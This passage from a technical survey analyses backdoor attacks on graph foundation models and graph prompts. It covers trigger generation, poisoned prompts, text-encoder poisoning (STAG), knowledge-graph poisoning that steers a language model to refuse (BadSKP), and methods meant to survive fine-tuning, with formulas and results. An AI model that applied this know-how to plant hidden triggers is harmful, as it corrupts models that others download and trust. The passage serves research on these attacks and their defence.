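6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the results settle.

The full objective is a minimisation with two other problems inside it:

$$\min_{\theta_g}\ \mathcal{L}_g(\theta_g,\ p^*+\delta^*,\ \theta_\tau^*)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad p^*, \theta_\tau^* = \arg\min_{p,\,\theta_\tau}\big[\mathcal{L}_c(p,\theta_\tau) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_b(p+\delta^*,\theta_\tau)\big], \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_b(p+\delta,\theta_\tau)$$

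where

- $p$ is the prompt, and $\theta_\tau$ and $\theta_g$ are the parameters of the task head and trigger generator;
- $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the classification loss on clean labelled nodes;
- $\mathcal{L}_b$ is the loss on the poisoned nodes, with the target class as the correct answer;
- $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the same kind of loss over unlabelled nodes in general;
- $\delta$ is a change to the prompt, no larger than $\epsilon$;
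- $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the backdoor.

On Cora, Lin and colleagues found the best balance at $\lambda = 50$ and $\epsilon = 5$.

### How well TGPA worked

The experiments covered GraphPrompt, ProG and GPPT. GPPT turns classification into link prediction by learning a vector for each class and predicting which one a node would link to. The attacker and the user had the same dataset, with 100 labelled nodes per class. Lin and colleagues call this few-shot learning, although DGI's test on Cora used only 20 labelled nodes per class.

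The last column of the table gives the highest attack success rate among the three adapted attacks and a version of TGPA that uses a fixed random subgraph as its trigger.

| Dataset | Prompting method | Accuracy without an attack (%) | Accuracy with TGPA (%) | TGPA's success rate (%) | Best alternative's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GraphPrompt | 73.7 | 73.2 | 91.3 | 32.0 |
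| Cora | ProG | 66.2 | 63.7 | 71.7 | 25.1 |
| Cora | GPPT | 74.4 | 74.4 | 81.9 | 53.2 |
| CiteSeer | GraphPrompt | 64.4 | 62.7 | 94.2 | 39.4 |
| CiteSeer | ProG | 62.0 | 61.0 | 75.0 | 49.0 |
| CiteSeer | GPPT | 62.0 | 62.1 | 73.6 | 63.6 |
| PubMed | GraphPrompt | 71.0 | 70.4 | 88.3 | 31.4 |
| PubMed | ProG | 67.6 | 64.7 | 100 | 50.0 |
| PubMed | GPPT | 78.1 | 78.1 | 70.8 | 51.4 |

TGPA never lowered accuracy by more than three points, so a user would be unlikely to notice the attack from the drop in accuracy. Its success rates are strongest for GraphPrompt. With GPPT on CiteSeer, TGPA was only ten points ahead of SBA, which used a fixed random subgraph and a clean prompt. Lin and colleagues don't report flipping rates, so many of SBA's successes there, and some of TGPA's, may be ordinary errors.

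The attack also worked on other encoders, though less often on Cora, where it succeeded 78.2% of the time with a GAT and 72.1% with GraphSAGE, another common graph network. When the encoder was pretrained on PubMed and the user's data were Cora or CiteSeer, the success rate was between 81.9% and 97.1%, so TGPA doesn't need the pretraining data to match the task. However, the attacker still trained the prompt on the user's own dataset, and these experiments didn't test an attacker who lacks it.

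### When the user retrains the head

The term $\delta^*$ makes the backdoor tolerate changes to the prompt, although a user may be more likely to retrain the head. In GraphPrompt, these changes have similar effects because the similarity between a node and a class centre $c$ depends on the sum $\sum_j p_j h_j c_j$, where $p$ is the prompt and $h$ is the node's embedding. Raising $p_j$ by 20% changes this sum in the same way as raising $c_j$ by 20%. A backdoor that tolerates small changes to the prompt will therefore tolerate some changes to the class centres. The effects are not identical, because a new prompt rescales every centre in the same way, while new labelled examples move each centre separately.

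Lin and colleagues tested head retraining only with GraphPrompt. GraphPrompt's head has no weights, so retraining it means adding clean nodes to the sums and recomputing the centres. They also tested the case where a user discards the attacker's head and builds a new one from clean data. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Dataset | Attacker's head (%) | Attacker's head after retraining (%) | After retraining, if the attack omits the $\delta^*$ term (%) | User's own head (%) |
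|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.3 | 76.3 | 41.0 | 81.0 |
| CiteSeer | 94.2 | 78.1 | 45.2 | 87.5 |
| PubMed | 88.3 | 74.6 | 37.6 | 81.0 |

According to the paper's text, the success rate falls by less than 5% after retraining, but the paper's tables show falls of about 14 to 16 percentage points. The $\delta^*$ term still makes a large difference, since without it the success rate would have fallen to 45% or below.

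The backdoor did better with the user's own head than with a retrained one, which is odd because the user's head contains none of the attacker's poisoned examples. The two tests must differ in some other way. On Cora, retraining lowered accuracy from 73.7% to 67.6% even without an attack, while a head built from clean data scored 72.7%. A user who checked accuracy would have little reason to keep the retrained head.

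These results may not extend to ProG and GPPT, whose heads have trainable weights. A user can change such a head more freely, and could perhaps remove more of the backdoor.

### How much of the backdoor is in the prompt?

Zhang and colleagues' natural backdoor worked with a clean encoder and a clean head. TGPA's attacker has everything that attack requires, and so might be able to search for a good trigger without poisoning the prompt.

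Lin and colleagues have some evidence that the prompt matters. When they added random noise to a clean prompt instead of poisoning it, the attack's success rate fell considerably. But the noise could also have disturbed the trigger, so this doesn't quite test a clean prompt. Their version of GTA, which trained a trigger generator on the backdoor loss alone and used a clean prompt, is a closer test. It succeeded only 28.8% of the time with GraphPrompt on Cora.

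That figure is surprisingly low. The encoder in these experiments sums the vectors of all nodes in the victim's neighbourhood, so each trigger node contributes directly to the result, and a generator that can freely choose those nodes' features should influence it heavily. The adapted GTA may have been a weak baseline. A better test would train TGPA's own generator against a clean prompt. If that worked nearly as well, replacing a suspicious prompt with a clean one would give the user little protection.

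### Krait uses prompts as triggers

A ProG prompt and a typical graph trigger are both small groups of nodes attached to an input. In *Krait*, Song, Singh and Palanisamy (2024) exploit this resemblance by using prompt tuning to make the trigger. Their attacker can poison the user's labelled graph, read embeddings and customise the loss, but cannot see the pretraining data or change the encoder.

Krait chooses which nodes to poison before any training begins. It looks for nodes whose neighbours mostly belong to one other class, since a classifier is already likely to get these wrong. The score for node $v$ is

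$$\text{LNH}(v) = (1 - s_v)\sum_{y}\left|\tau_v(y) - \frac{1}{m}\right|$$

where $s_v$ is the share of $v$'s neighbours with the same label as $v$, $\tau_v(y)$ is the share with label $y$, and $m$ is the number of classes. LNH stands for label non-uniformity homophily. With three classes, a node surrounded entirely by one other class scores 1.33. If its neighbours are split equally between the two other classes, it scores 0.67, and if they all share its own class, it scores 0. The attacker takes the highest-scoring nodes and prefers those with few neighbours, which a trigger can influence more easily.

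Krait has three ways to make a trigger:

- **Invoke:** the attacker runs prompt tuning on a private copy of the data in which most victim-class nodes (for instance, 90%) have the target label. The resulting prompt becomes a fixed trigger for the poisoned nodes, and ordinary prompt tuning follows.
- **Interact:** within one tuning run, the attacker gets a prompt for the poisoned nodes alone, which serves as the trigger, and then tunes a normal prompt for every node.
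- **Modify:** the attacker reverses this order, applying the normal prompt first and then adding a second one of the same size to the poisoned nodes.

The loss combines ordinary classification, with the target label on poisoned nodes, and a term that moves those nodes closer to the centre of the target class:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{\alpha}{|V_p|}\sum_{j \in V_p}\max\big(0,\ \beta - (a_j - b_j)\big)$$

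Here $V_p$ is the set of poisoned nodes, $a_j$ is node $j$'s similarity to the target class's centre, and $b_j$ is its similarity to the centre of its original class. Song and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 and $\beta$ to 1. A poisoned node with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 has a penalty of 0.8, which falls to 0.2 if training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1. Song and colleagues added the penalty because they had found that prompt tuning narrows the gap between the two similarities, which works against the attacker.

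### Two poisoned nodes, or many more?

Song and colleagues tested Krait on ProG with a graph transformer pretrained by GraphCL. In a one-to-one attack, the trigger makes the model classify nodes from the smallest class as the largest class. An all-to-one attack does the same to nodes from all other classes, and an all-to-all attack makes the model assign nodes from each class to the next class in a list. The trigger had ten nodes and was the same for every victim. Each table cell gives the success rates for Invoke, Interact and Modify, in that order.

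| Pretraining data and user's data | One-to-one (%) | All-to-one (%) | All-to-all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer, then Cora | 100 / 62.2 / 59.6 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 6.7 / 31.8 / 31.9 |
| Physics, then CiteSeer | 100 / 31.8 / 43.3 | 100 / 99.9 / 100 | 8.8 / 17.3 / 16.1 |
| Physics, then Computers | 99.5 / 31.1 / 38.1 | 100 / 99.8 / 99.6 | 25.3 / 18.4 / 17.8 |

The paper reports that Krait can succeed every time in a one-to-one attack after poisoning as few as two nodes, but only with the Invoke method. The other two methods succeeded between 31% and 62% of the time in one-to-one attacks. In an all-to-one attack, Krait can succeed every time after poisoning as few as 22 nodes. All-to-all attacks mostly failed, which makes sense because a single trigger can hardly redirect each class to a different label.

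The figure of two nodes also excludes the private run that Invoke needs. In that run, prompt tuning shapes the trigger on many relabelled nodes before the attacker poisons the two in the final run. The trigger might work even if the attacker poisoned no nodes in the final run, but Song and colleagues don't report that test. So, as with TGPA, it is unclear how much of the backdoor depends on the poisoned prompt.

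Invoke's node-selection score, LNH, contributes much less to the attack's success than its extra loss term. In the one-to-one attack on Cora, the success rate was 94.2% with randomly chosen nodes and no extra loss term, 95.6% with nodes chosen by LNH, and 100% with both LNH and the loss term. On CiteSeer, LNH lowered the rate from 83.6% to 78.8%, and adding the loss term raised it to 100%. In the all-to-one attack on Cora, the same three settings gave 29.1%, 38.7% and 100%.

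In the black-box variant, the attacker can't see embeddings or change the user's loss. They make the trigger with their own copy of the open-source ProG software and attach it to some nodes of the user's graph, and the user's ordinary prompt tuning then builds the backdoor into the prompt. Song and colleagues poisoned more nodes here, nine in the one-to-one attack and 96 in the all-to-one attack. When the attacker's encoder was a graph transformer like the user's, both attacks succeeded every time. With a GCN, the one-to-one attack succeeded 41.3% of the time and the all-to-one attack 98.4%. With a GAT, the rates were 26.7% and 71.5%. The attacker therefore needs to know the type of encoder for the one-to-one attack to work reliably.

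Song and colleagues argue that many other prompting methods are special cases of ProG. Lin and colleagues dispute that Krait covers these methods, because Krait's triggers are groups of nodes and GraphPrompt's prompt is a single vector. They also object that Krait doesn't account for users who retrain the prompt or head.

### When nodes carry text

In some graph foundation models, each node has a text, such as a paper's abstract, and a language model turns it into the node's features. Xue, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, attack models of this kind with a method called DTGBA. Their main target is GraphCLIP, which has a graph encoder and a text encoder that share one embedding space. It needs no task head, because the text encoder turns a description of each class into an embedding and the model picks the class closest to the node:

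$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(g(\mathcal{E},\ \mathcal{X}+p),\ f(y)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the graph encoder, $f$ the text encoder, $\mathcal{E}$ the edges around the node, $\mathcal{X}$ the node features, $y$ a class description and $p$ the prompt. Both encoders stay frozen, so the prompt is the only part of the classifier that an attacker can train.

In TGPA, the trigger generator can choose any numbers as node features, whereas Xue and colleagues assume that the attacker can edit a node's text but not the numbers that the language model computes from it. When they prevented older attacks from optimising these features, the attacks did much worse. On Cora, with five labelled examples per class, GTA, UGBA and a third attack, GDBA, succeeded about 68% of the time but lowered accuracy from 71% to about 58%.

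To create DTGBA's text trigger, the attacker asks a large language model to rewrite the victim's own text so that it keeps its meaning but looks as if it belongs to the target class. In one example, the target class was case-based reasoning and the original abstract was about comparing sequences. The language model replaced one sentence with a claim that case-based reasoning could improve the comparison. Automatic similarity scores remained high because the rest of the text barely changed, but the new abstract made a claim that the original did not.

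The nodes in the structure trigger use texts from a pool that the attacker has collected from the graph. A small neural network selects texts that suit the victim, and a second network determines which trigger nodes to connect to one another. A single edge connects the group to the victim. Choosing among existing texts gives the attacker indirect control over features. On Cora, there are about 3.3 billion ways to choose three papers from the other 2,707, so some combinations are likely to push the embedding in a useful direction.

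Training alternates between the prompt and the trigger networks, much as in TGPA. The prompt is trained to minimise a clean loss and a backdoor loss. The trigger networks are trained to minimise the same backdoor loss and two others. The first makes connected trigger nodes similar to one another and to the victim, and the second is meant to separate triggered embeddings from clean ones. The printed formula for the second would instead draw the embeddings together, probably because its minus sign is a misprint.

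The table shows the results with both triggers and five labelled examples per class. WikiCS contains Wikipedia articles on computer science, and History contains descriptions of history books.

| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack (%) | Three trigger nodes: accuracy / success rate (%) | One trigger node: accuracy / success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 70.7 | 68.9 / 94.4 | 68.8 / 84.4 |
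| CiteSeer | 71.8 | 69.7 / 93.9 | 69.4 / 79.1 |
| WikiCS | 71.4 | 68.3 / 86.1 | 68.4 / 77.6 |
| History | 48.4 | 48.5 / 98.3 | 48.9 / 72.0 |

Xue and colleagues show the results for each trigger alone only in a chart, without exact figures. They report that removing the structure trigger weakens the attack most. In another experiment, adding the text trigger to the structure trigger raised the success rate by only 1.7 on Cora, with the rewriting instruction that worked best there, and by 3.4 on CiteSeer with the same instruction. If these are percentage points and the test used three trigger nodes, the structure trigger alone would have succeeded about 93% of the time on Cora and 91% on CiteSeer. Replacing or deleting single words made the attack slightly less effective on Cora.

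The closest approximation to a result for text alone comes from a text-only classifier, which assigned 39.0% of the rewritten Cora texts and 9.1% of the rewritten CiteSeer texts to the target class. The text trigger also raised clean accuracy on Cora by three to four points, perhaps because the prompt has to distort clean embeddings less when the text already points towards the target class.

The need for two triggers also depends on the model. Xue and colleagues repeated the attack on G2P2, which places its prompt in front of the class descriptions instead of adding it to node features. On Cora with three trigger nodes, DTGBA succeeded 100% of the time and UGBA 99.99%, with nearly the same clean accuracy. However, G2P2 was a weak classifier even without an attack, scoring only 37.8% on this five-class task.

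### Prompt attacks from 2026

In DTGBA, the user trains neither encoder. STAG, the attack Lin and colleagues present in *Trojaning the Alignment* (August 2026), instead targets a user who downloads a frozen text encoder and trains a graph encoder to match it. The attacker publishes the text encoder with a soft prompt (a set of learned vectors) built in, and also adds trigger phrases and trigger nodes to a public graph without changing any labels.

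The soft prompt stays in the text encoder, where it shifts the embeddings of texts that contain the trigger phrase towards the target class. The user then trains the graph encoder to match each node's graph embedding to its text embedding. This training copies the backdoor into the graph encoder, which learns to map nodes with the trigger subgraph to the same region. To make the added nodes harder to notice, STAG gives them readable texts and keeps the number of connections around each victim close to normal.

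Lin and colleagues report that STAG is effective and hard to notice, and they argue that the attacker needs both parts. They adapted PoisonPrompt, a backdoor attack on language-model prompts, to three graph foundation models, and it succeeded between 1.7% and 31.4% of the time. It also lowered the accuracy of one model, GraphGPT, from 92.5% to 25.5% on Cora. This drop suggests that the adapted attack, like CrossBA, was poorly suited to these models, so its low success rate is weak evidence that no text-only attack could work.

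*BadSKP* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of graph prompt, used in systems that answer questions using a knowledge graph, whose nodes are things such as universities and newspapers. A graph encoder turns the relevant part of the graph into a vector, which serves as the prompt. The language model receives this vector along with the question and the same facts as text. The system computes a new prompt for every question, whereas a GraphPrompt prompt is the same for every input.

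This kind of prompt can protect against a simple attack. The researchers added a request for someone's personal information to the text of the node for Cornell University, then asked ten questions about the university. Three systems that used only text refused to answer, while two that also used a graph prompt answered correctly. When the researchers replaced the graph prompt in one of these two with zeros or random numbers, that system refused too, so its protection came from the graph's content and not just from having an extra input.

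BadSKP plants a backdoor by changing what the graph prompt contains. The attacker finds node embeddings that steer the language model towards a refusal or an irrelevant answer, then writes fluent node texts that produce similar embeddings. In the frozen setting, the attacker only adds and edits nodes in the knowledge graph, and all the model's parameters remain clean. In the "trojaned" setting, the attacker also supplies the module that turns graphs into prompts, and trains it so that the backdoor will survive later fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues report high success in both settings, but their attacker knows the whole system, including the language model's parameters, which they describe as a worst case.

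### How realistic are the supply routes?

The three attacks on learned graph prompts make different demands on the attacker and allow the user different changes.

| Attack | Attacker's access | What the attacker trains | Trigger | What the user may change in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGPA | The frozen encoder, and the user's task, dataset and prompting method | Prompt, task head and trigger generator | Seven generated nodes, different for each victim | The task head, the prompt or both |
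| Krait | The user's labelled graph and part of the tuning process, including embeddings and the loss except in the black-box variant | Prompt, task head and trigger | Ten nodes, the same for every victim | Nothing after the attack |
| DTGBA | The frozen model, the labelled data and the texts of nodes to be classified | Prompt and the networks that choose the structure trigger | A rewritten text, plus one or three nodes with existing texts | The prompt |

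Users have little reason to download a prompt, because it suits only one task and takes little computation to train. Someone with 100 labelled nodes per class, as in the TGPA experiments, could easily train their own. TGPA's attacker also needs the user's dataset, so a user with a private graph would have to hand it over. These conditions fit a contractor better than an anonymous publisher. A dishonest contractor could also tamper with the encoder, but the user might detect that by comparing the encoder with its original file. This check would not detect TGPA, which leaves the encoder unchanged.

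Song and colleagues suggest three kinds of attacker who might use Krait. The first is a malicious user of a platform that lets customers train models, but this harms others only if they use the result. The second is a malicious model provider, who would usually have more direct ways to plant a backdoor. The third is someone at a company where one department pretrains the encoder and another adapts it. This case is the most plausible, because someone in the second department could have exactly the access that Krait needs. They leave tests on real platforms to future work.

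Xue and colleagues expect users to find prompts on sites such as Hugging Face. Their real-world example is PoisonGPT, an altered language model that stayed on that site for days. It shows that people can publish harmful models there, but not that anyone shares graph prompts this way. Still, DTGBA is the strongest argument that an anonymous publisher could be a threat. When the attacker trained the prompt on Cora and the user applied it to CiteSeer, with the same set of classes, the attack succeeded 89.0% of the time. A user with no labelled data would have a good reason to download such a prompt.

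DTGBA's trigger is also easier to use in practice, at least in its one-node form. If the trigger node is already in the graph, an author can carry out the attack by rewriting their own abstract and citing one more paper. With three trigger nodes, the attacker may also need citations between other people's papers, or would have to publish copies of those papers.

STAG depends on a more common habit, since people who build these models routinely download text encoders, but the same user must adopt both the attacker's encoder and the poisoned graph. In BadSKP's frozen setting, the attacker needs write access to a knowledge graph that the system consults, and no download is required. Getting that access is realistic where the graph is public, but the attacker must also know the system well enough to compute gradients through it.

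## Does the backdoor survive linear probing, fine-tuning and prompt tuning?

Someone who downloads an encoder normally trains a task head, a prompt or the encoder itself before using it. The attacker does not control this training, so the backdoor has to survive it.

### Why linear probing usually preserves the backdoor

Linear probing trains only the classification head and leaves the encoder frozen, so the embeddings of triggered inputs don't change. If those embeddings lie close enough to the target embedding, a linear head has to give them all the same label.

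Let $t$ be the target embedding and $y_t$ the class that the head assigns to it. For an embedding $z$, the head gives each class $j$ a score, or logit, of $w_j \cdot z + b_j$, and picks the class with the highest. At the target embedding, the margin of $y_t$ over another class $j$ is

$$m_j = (w_{y_t} - w_j)\cdot t + b_{y_t} - b_j$$

A triggered input has the embedding $t + r$, where the error $r$ has length at most $e$. The error changes the margin by $(w_{y_t} - w_j)\cdot r$, which can't be lower than $-e\,\|w_{y_t} - w_j\|$. Every triggered input therefore gets the label $y_t$ if

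$$e < \min_{j \neq y_t} \frac{m_j}{\|w_{y_t} - w_j\|}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the target embedding to the nearest decision boundary. If the margin over the closest competing class is 2 and the weight difference has norm 4, this distance is 2/4 = 0.5.

Attackers usually work with cosine similarity instead of distance. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart. A similarity of 0.95 gives a distance of 0.32, which is within the limit. A similarity of 0.85 gives 0.55, at which the label is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. If the head has no bias terms, the boundary in this example is 30 degrees from the target embedding, and a similarity of 0.85 corresponds to about 32 degrees, so only an error that points almost straight at the boundary would change the label.

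Training the head for longer doesn't necessarily help the user. If training doubles all the weights and biases, the margin rises to 4 and the norm to 8, so the limit is still 0.5. To help, training would have to move the head's boundary, and nothing in the clean training data particularly favours moving it towards the triggered embeddings.

The condition applies to each input separately, while attackers optimise an average. Suppose the average similarity to the target embedding is 0.95, which is 0.05 short of a perfect match. An embedding outside the limit of 0.5 has a similarity of at most 0.875, so it is at least 0.125 short. At most 0.05/0.125, or 40%, of triggered inputs can therefore be outside the limit. If the average is 0.99, at most 8% can be.

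The experiments fit this account, although none of the attack papers reports the distances and margins needed to check it directly. Zhang and colleagues trained each classifier for 1,000 passes on top of the encoder, and measured GCBA's high success rates after that training. Sui and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a GCBA-backdoored encoder on Cora using t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. The triggered nodes formed one tight cluster, whatever their original class. This supports a collision, but t-SNE distorts distances, so the plot can't be used to measure $e$.

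### What a prompt can do to the collision

With a sum or average readout, a GraphPrompt prompt $p$ can't separate two identical embeddings, but it can increase a distance of $e$ between two similar ones to as much as $e \times \max_j |p_j|$. If the largest $|p_j|$ is 1.5, a distance of 0.32 could grow to 0.48. A large entry in $p$ isn't enough to separate triggered inputs, because the prompt also moves the clean embeddings and changes where the head puts its boundaries. The prompt would have to magnify the small differences among triggered embeddings much more than the differences between classes.

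ProG has no such limit, but CrossBA usually survived ProG's prompts too. Lyu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen in all their tests, so their results apply to prompt tuning, not fine-tuning.

A backdoor inside the prompt is more vulnerable to removal, because the user may retrain the prompt. The TGPA backdoor mostly survived retraining of the head, but a user who discards the prompt also removes whatever the attacker put in it.

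### What fine-tuning can change

In full fine-tuning, the user updates the encoder along with the head. The user's data contain no triggers, so no term in the loss directly strengthens or weakens the backdoor. The backdoor can still change because triggered and clean inputs pass through the same parameters.

A single linear layer with weight matrix $W$ shows how. Let $\tau$ be the features that a trigger adds to a victim's input, so that the trigger adds $W\tau$ to the embedding. A gradient step on a clean node with features $c$ changes $W$ by $-\eta g c^\top$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The trigger's contribution then changes by

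$$\Delta(W\tau) = -\eta\, g\,(c \cdot \tau)$$

If none of the trigger's words appear in the user's papers, $c \cdot \tau$ is zero and the step does not change the trigger's contribution.

The backdoor may fail even if fine-tuning doesn't change the weight of the trigger's rare word. Suppose a classifier puts papers with a positive score in the target class. A common biology word has weight −1 and the trigger's rare word has weight 3. A clean biology paper scores −1, and the same paper with the trigger scores 2, so the backdoor works. If fine-tuning lowers the biology word's weight to −2, the triggered paper scores 1 and is still put in the target class. If fine-tuning lowers it to −4, the triggered paper scores −1 and the backdoor fails.

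Fine-tuning can also help the attacker. If a few genuine target-class papers contain the rare word, training tends to raise the word's weight, which strengthens the trigger.

Real encoders have several layers. A trigger's rare words may have their own weights in the first layer, but their signal then passes through later layers that also process clean inputs. Weight decay shrinks even unused weights a little at every step. At the learning rate of 0.001 and decay of 0.1 that Zhang and colleagues used for their classifiers, an unused weight would shrink by about 5% in 500 steps. CrossBA's triggers lack the protection of rare words, because Lyu and colleagues compressed the features to 100 numbers that all nodes share.

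The earlier limit roughly shows how much change a backdoor can tolerate. If triggered embeddings start within 0.32 of the target embedding, and the new head has a limit of 0.5 there, fine-tuning can move them by up to 0.18 without changing their label. If they move further but stay together, they may land in a different class and still share a label. That would matter to an attacker who needs one particular class, but not to one who only wants errors.

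### Does labelled fine-tuning strengthen a backdoor?

Sui and colleagues make the stronger claim that fine-tuning on labelled data moves the trigger closer to the target class and raises the attack success rate. They give this as a reason for avoiding labels in GDetox, their method for repairing encoders. The effect is possible because a backdoored encoder already places triggered nodes near the target class, so training that draws the class's own nodes together could draw in the triggered nodes too.

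The GDetox paper doesn't report the attack's success rate before and after ordinary labelled fine-tuning, which would be the obvious test. The closest evidence comes from two experiments that each changed one part of GDetox. Both used distillation, in which one encoder (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher).

In the first experiment, they distilled the class scores using labelled data. They cite the result as evidence for their claim because much of the backdoor remained. Labelled distillation was a poor repair, but it did weaken the backdoor on every dataset. The attack's success rate fell from 88.2% to about 46.5% on Cora, from 88.3% to about 40.1% on CiteSeer, from 81.6% to about 43.7% on PubMed and from 59.3% to about 35.6% on Flickr. The rates after distillation were calculated by adding the reported differences to GDetox's own results.

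In the second experiment, the teacher was the backdoored encoder after ordinary fine-tuning. The student had success rates between about 10% and 19%, compared with less than 4% for the full method. This suggests that the fine-tuned teacher still had some of the backdoor. Sui and colleagues don't report the teacher's own success rate, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor.

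Training the whole GCBA-backdoored encoder further on clean, unlabelled data weakened the backdoor, but most of it survived. The contrastive training ran for 500 passes on 5% of the Cora data, with added altered graphs designed to be difficult for the encoder. The attack's success rate fell from 88.2% to 59.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.4%. Three other ways of altering the graphs left success rates between 65.8% and 70.1%.

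It remains unclear whether labels affect the backdoor's survival. To test this directly, one could train two copies of the same backdoored encoder on the same clean nodes, one with labels and one without, and measure how well the backdoor survives in each.

### How GFM-BA prepares for fine-tuning

*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (November 2025) reports the most direct tests of whether a backdoor survives encoder fine-tuning. Its attack, GFM-BA, leaves the encoder unchanged, so the attacker can't protect the backdoor by modifying the encoder. Instead, the attacker trains the trigger generator to find triggers that will still work after someone else alters the encoder.

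The attacker selects 500 widely spread target embeddings from those of all pretraining nodes. It uses farthest point sampling, which starts from any point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. For example, if the embeddings were the numbers 0, 1, 2, 9, 10 and 20, the method could start from 0, then pick 20 and 10, taking one point from each group, whereas three random picks might all come from the first group.

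The paper offers a proof that the method covers more classes when their centres are farther apart. The proof works if the smallest distance between centres is more than four times the largest class radius, because the farthest point then always comes from a class not yet covered. For closer classes, it compares only lower bounds on distances, which doesn't establish the claim. The classes in the user's data may also differ from those in the pretraining graphs, so covering the pretraining classes doesn't guarantee covering the user's.

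Besides the losses that make the trigger effective and similar to the victim, the generator has a persistence loss, which is meant to protect against fine-tuning:

1. Blend pairs of pretraining graphs to imitate the unfamiliar data that a user might have.
2. Use the pretraining loss on these blended graphs to estimate how sensitive each encoder parameter is.
3. Make five copies of the encoder and add random noise to the most sensitive parameters in each.
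4. Train the generator to produce triggers that work on all five copies.

The noise is proportional to the size of each parameter, with a standard deviation of 10%. The paper gives the share of perturbed parameters as 0.2, which presumably means a fifth. If $\mathcal{L}_1$ to $\mathcal{L}_5$ are the effectiveness losses on the five copies, the persistence loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{per}} = \text{Var}(\mathcal{L}_1,\dots,\mathcal{L}_5) + \text{Mean}(\mathcal{L}_1,\dots,\mathcal{L}_5)$$

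The effectiveness loss is the negative of the similarity to the target embedding, so lower is better. If a trigger has losses of −1 on three copies and −0.6 on the other two, its mean is −0.84 and its variance is about 0.04, so its persistence loss, the sum of the two, is −0.80. A second trigger with a loss of −0.82 on every copy has a persistence loss of −0.82, which is lower even though the first trigger is better on average. In training, the generator minimises the effectiveness loss plus 0.1 times each of the other two losses.

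This resembles TGPA's protection against changes to the prompt, except that TGPA searches for the most harmful change, while GFM-BA samples random ones. Fine-tuning is neither random nor designed to harm the backdoor, so both methods approximate the changes it makes.

### Does the sensitivity score find the right parameters?

GFM-BA is based on the observation that fine-tuning changes most parameters very little. In a preliminary experiment, fine-tuning a two-layer GCN for 500 passes, with Cora as the user's dataset, caused large changes in only a few parameters. The paper compares this approach to backdoors in language models, where attackers use rare words as triggers because later training seldom updates those words' parameters.

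To predict which parameters will change, the paper borrows a score from pruning, the practice of deleting unimportant parameters from a network:

$$I(\theta_k) = \left(g_k\theta_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_k H_k\Theta\right)^2$$

Here $\theta_k$ is one parameter, $\Theta$ is the vector of all of them, $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta_k$, and $H_k$ is the corresponding row of second derivatives. The score estimates how much deleting $\theta_k$ would change the loss.

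The score doesn't measure how far fine-tuning will move a parameter. For example, if second derivatives are ignored, a parameter with a value of 0.01 and a gradient of 5 scores 0.0025, while one with a value of 1 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.01. The method therefore treats the second as more sensitive, although a plain gradient step would move the first 50 times as far. The score may still be useful on average, but the paper doesn't report whether the parameters it marks as insensitive are the ones that stayed still in the preliminary experiment.

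The paper also gives a theoretical argument, but it only weakly supports the method. The argument shows that, under certain assumptions, some parameter changes have almost no effect on the output for some input. It doesn't show that fine-tuning makes such changes, or that an attacker can build a trigger whose effect survives them.

### Results before and after fine-tuning

In the main experiments, across five datasets and three foundation models, GFM-BA succeeded 93.2% to 100% of the time when any fixed target class counted as a success, and 78.5% to 100% when the attacker had to reach a chosen class. The paper doesn't give the number of trial queries needed to find a suitable target embedding. If a seventh of the 500 embeddings fell in the desired class, random trials would take about seven attempts on average.

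The fine-tuning test covered two of the three models, SAMGPT and MDGPT, on Cora and two Amazon product networks, Photo and Computers. The user had five labelled nodes per class, or 35 to 50 per dataset. The table gives attack success rates, with any fixed target class counting as a success.

| Model and dataset | CrossBA before (%) | CrossBA after (%) | GFM-BA before (%) | GFM-BA after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
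| SAMGPT, Cora | 95.2 | 90.5 | 100 | 98.7 |
| SAMGPT, Photo | 96.8 | 87.4 | 100 | 96.0 |
| SAMGPT, Computers | 92.0 | 91.4 | 100 | 98.6 |
| MDGPT, Cora | 95.1 | 93.8 | 100 | 99.3 |
| MDGPT, Photo | 82.6 | 78.0 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| MDGPT, Computers | 82.0 | 79.6 | 99.2 | 98.4 |

GFM-BA's success rate never fell by more than four percentage points. CrossBA has no special protection against fine-tuning, but it still kept at least 90% of its original success rate in every case. On Computers with SAMGPT, CrossBA lost less than GFM-BA. The test set there has 100 nodes and the paper averages five runs, so CrossBA's loss amounts to about three more failures in 500 attempts and GFM-BA's to about seven.

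CrossBA's results also varied a lot between runs. On Cora with SAMGPT, the reported spread was 10.6 points before fine-tuning and 13.7 after, so the drop of 4.7 points could easily be chance. GFM-BA's drop of four points on Photo is more likely to be real, because its results varied much less.

The adapted versions of GCBA did worse. With SAMGPT, fine-tuning reduced their success rates from about 61% to between 52% and 55% on Cora, and from between 52% and 57% to between 39% and 44% on Photo. On Computers, the paper's figures conflict. GCBA_R's success rate falls from 66.6% in the main results to 28.8% after fine-tuning, and GCBA_M's falls from 68.0% to 40.6%, but the paper reports drops of only 6.6 and 5.6 points. Those drops would be correct if measured from the main results for GCOPE, the third model, instead of SAMGPT. If the error is only in the subtraction, fine-tuning lowered the two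 success rates by 38 and 27 points, far more than anywhere else in the test. If the rates after fine-tuning also come from GCOPE, the effect on SAMGPT is unknown.

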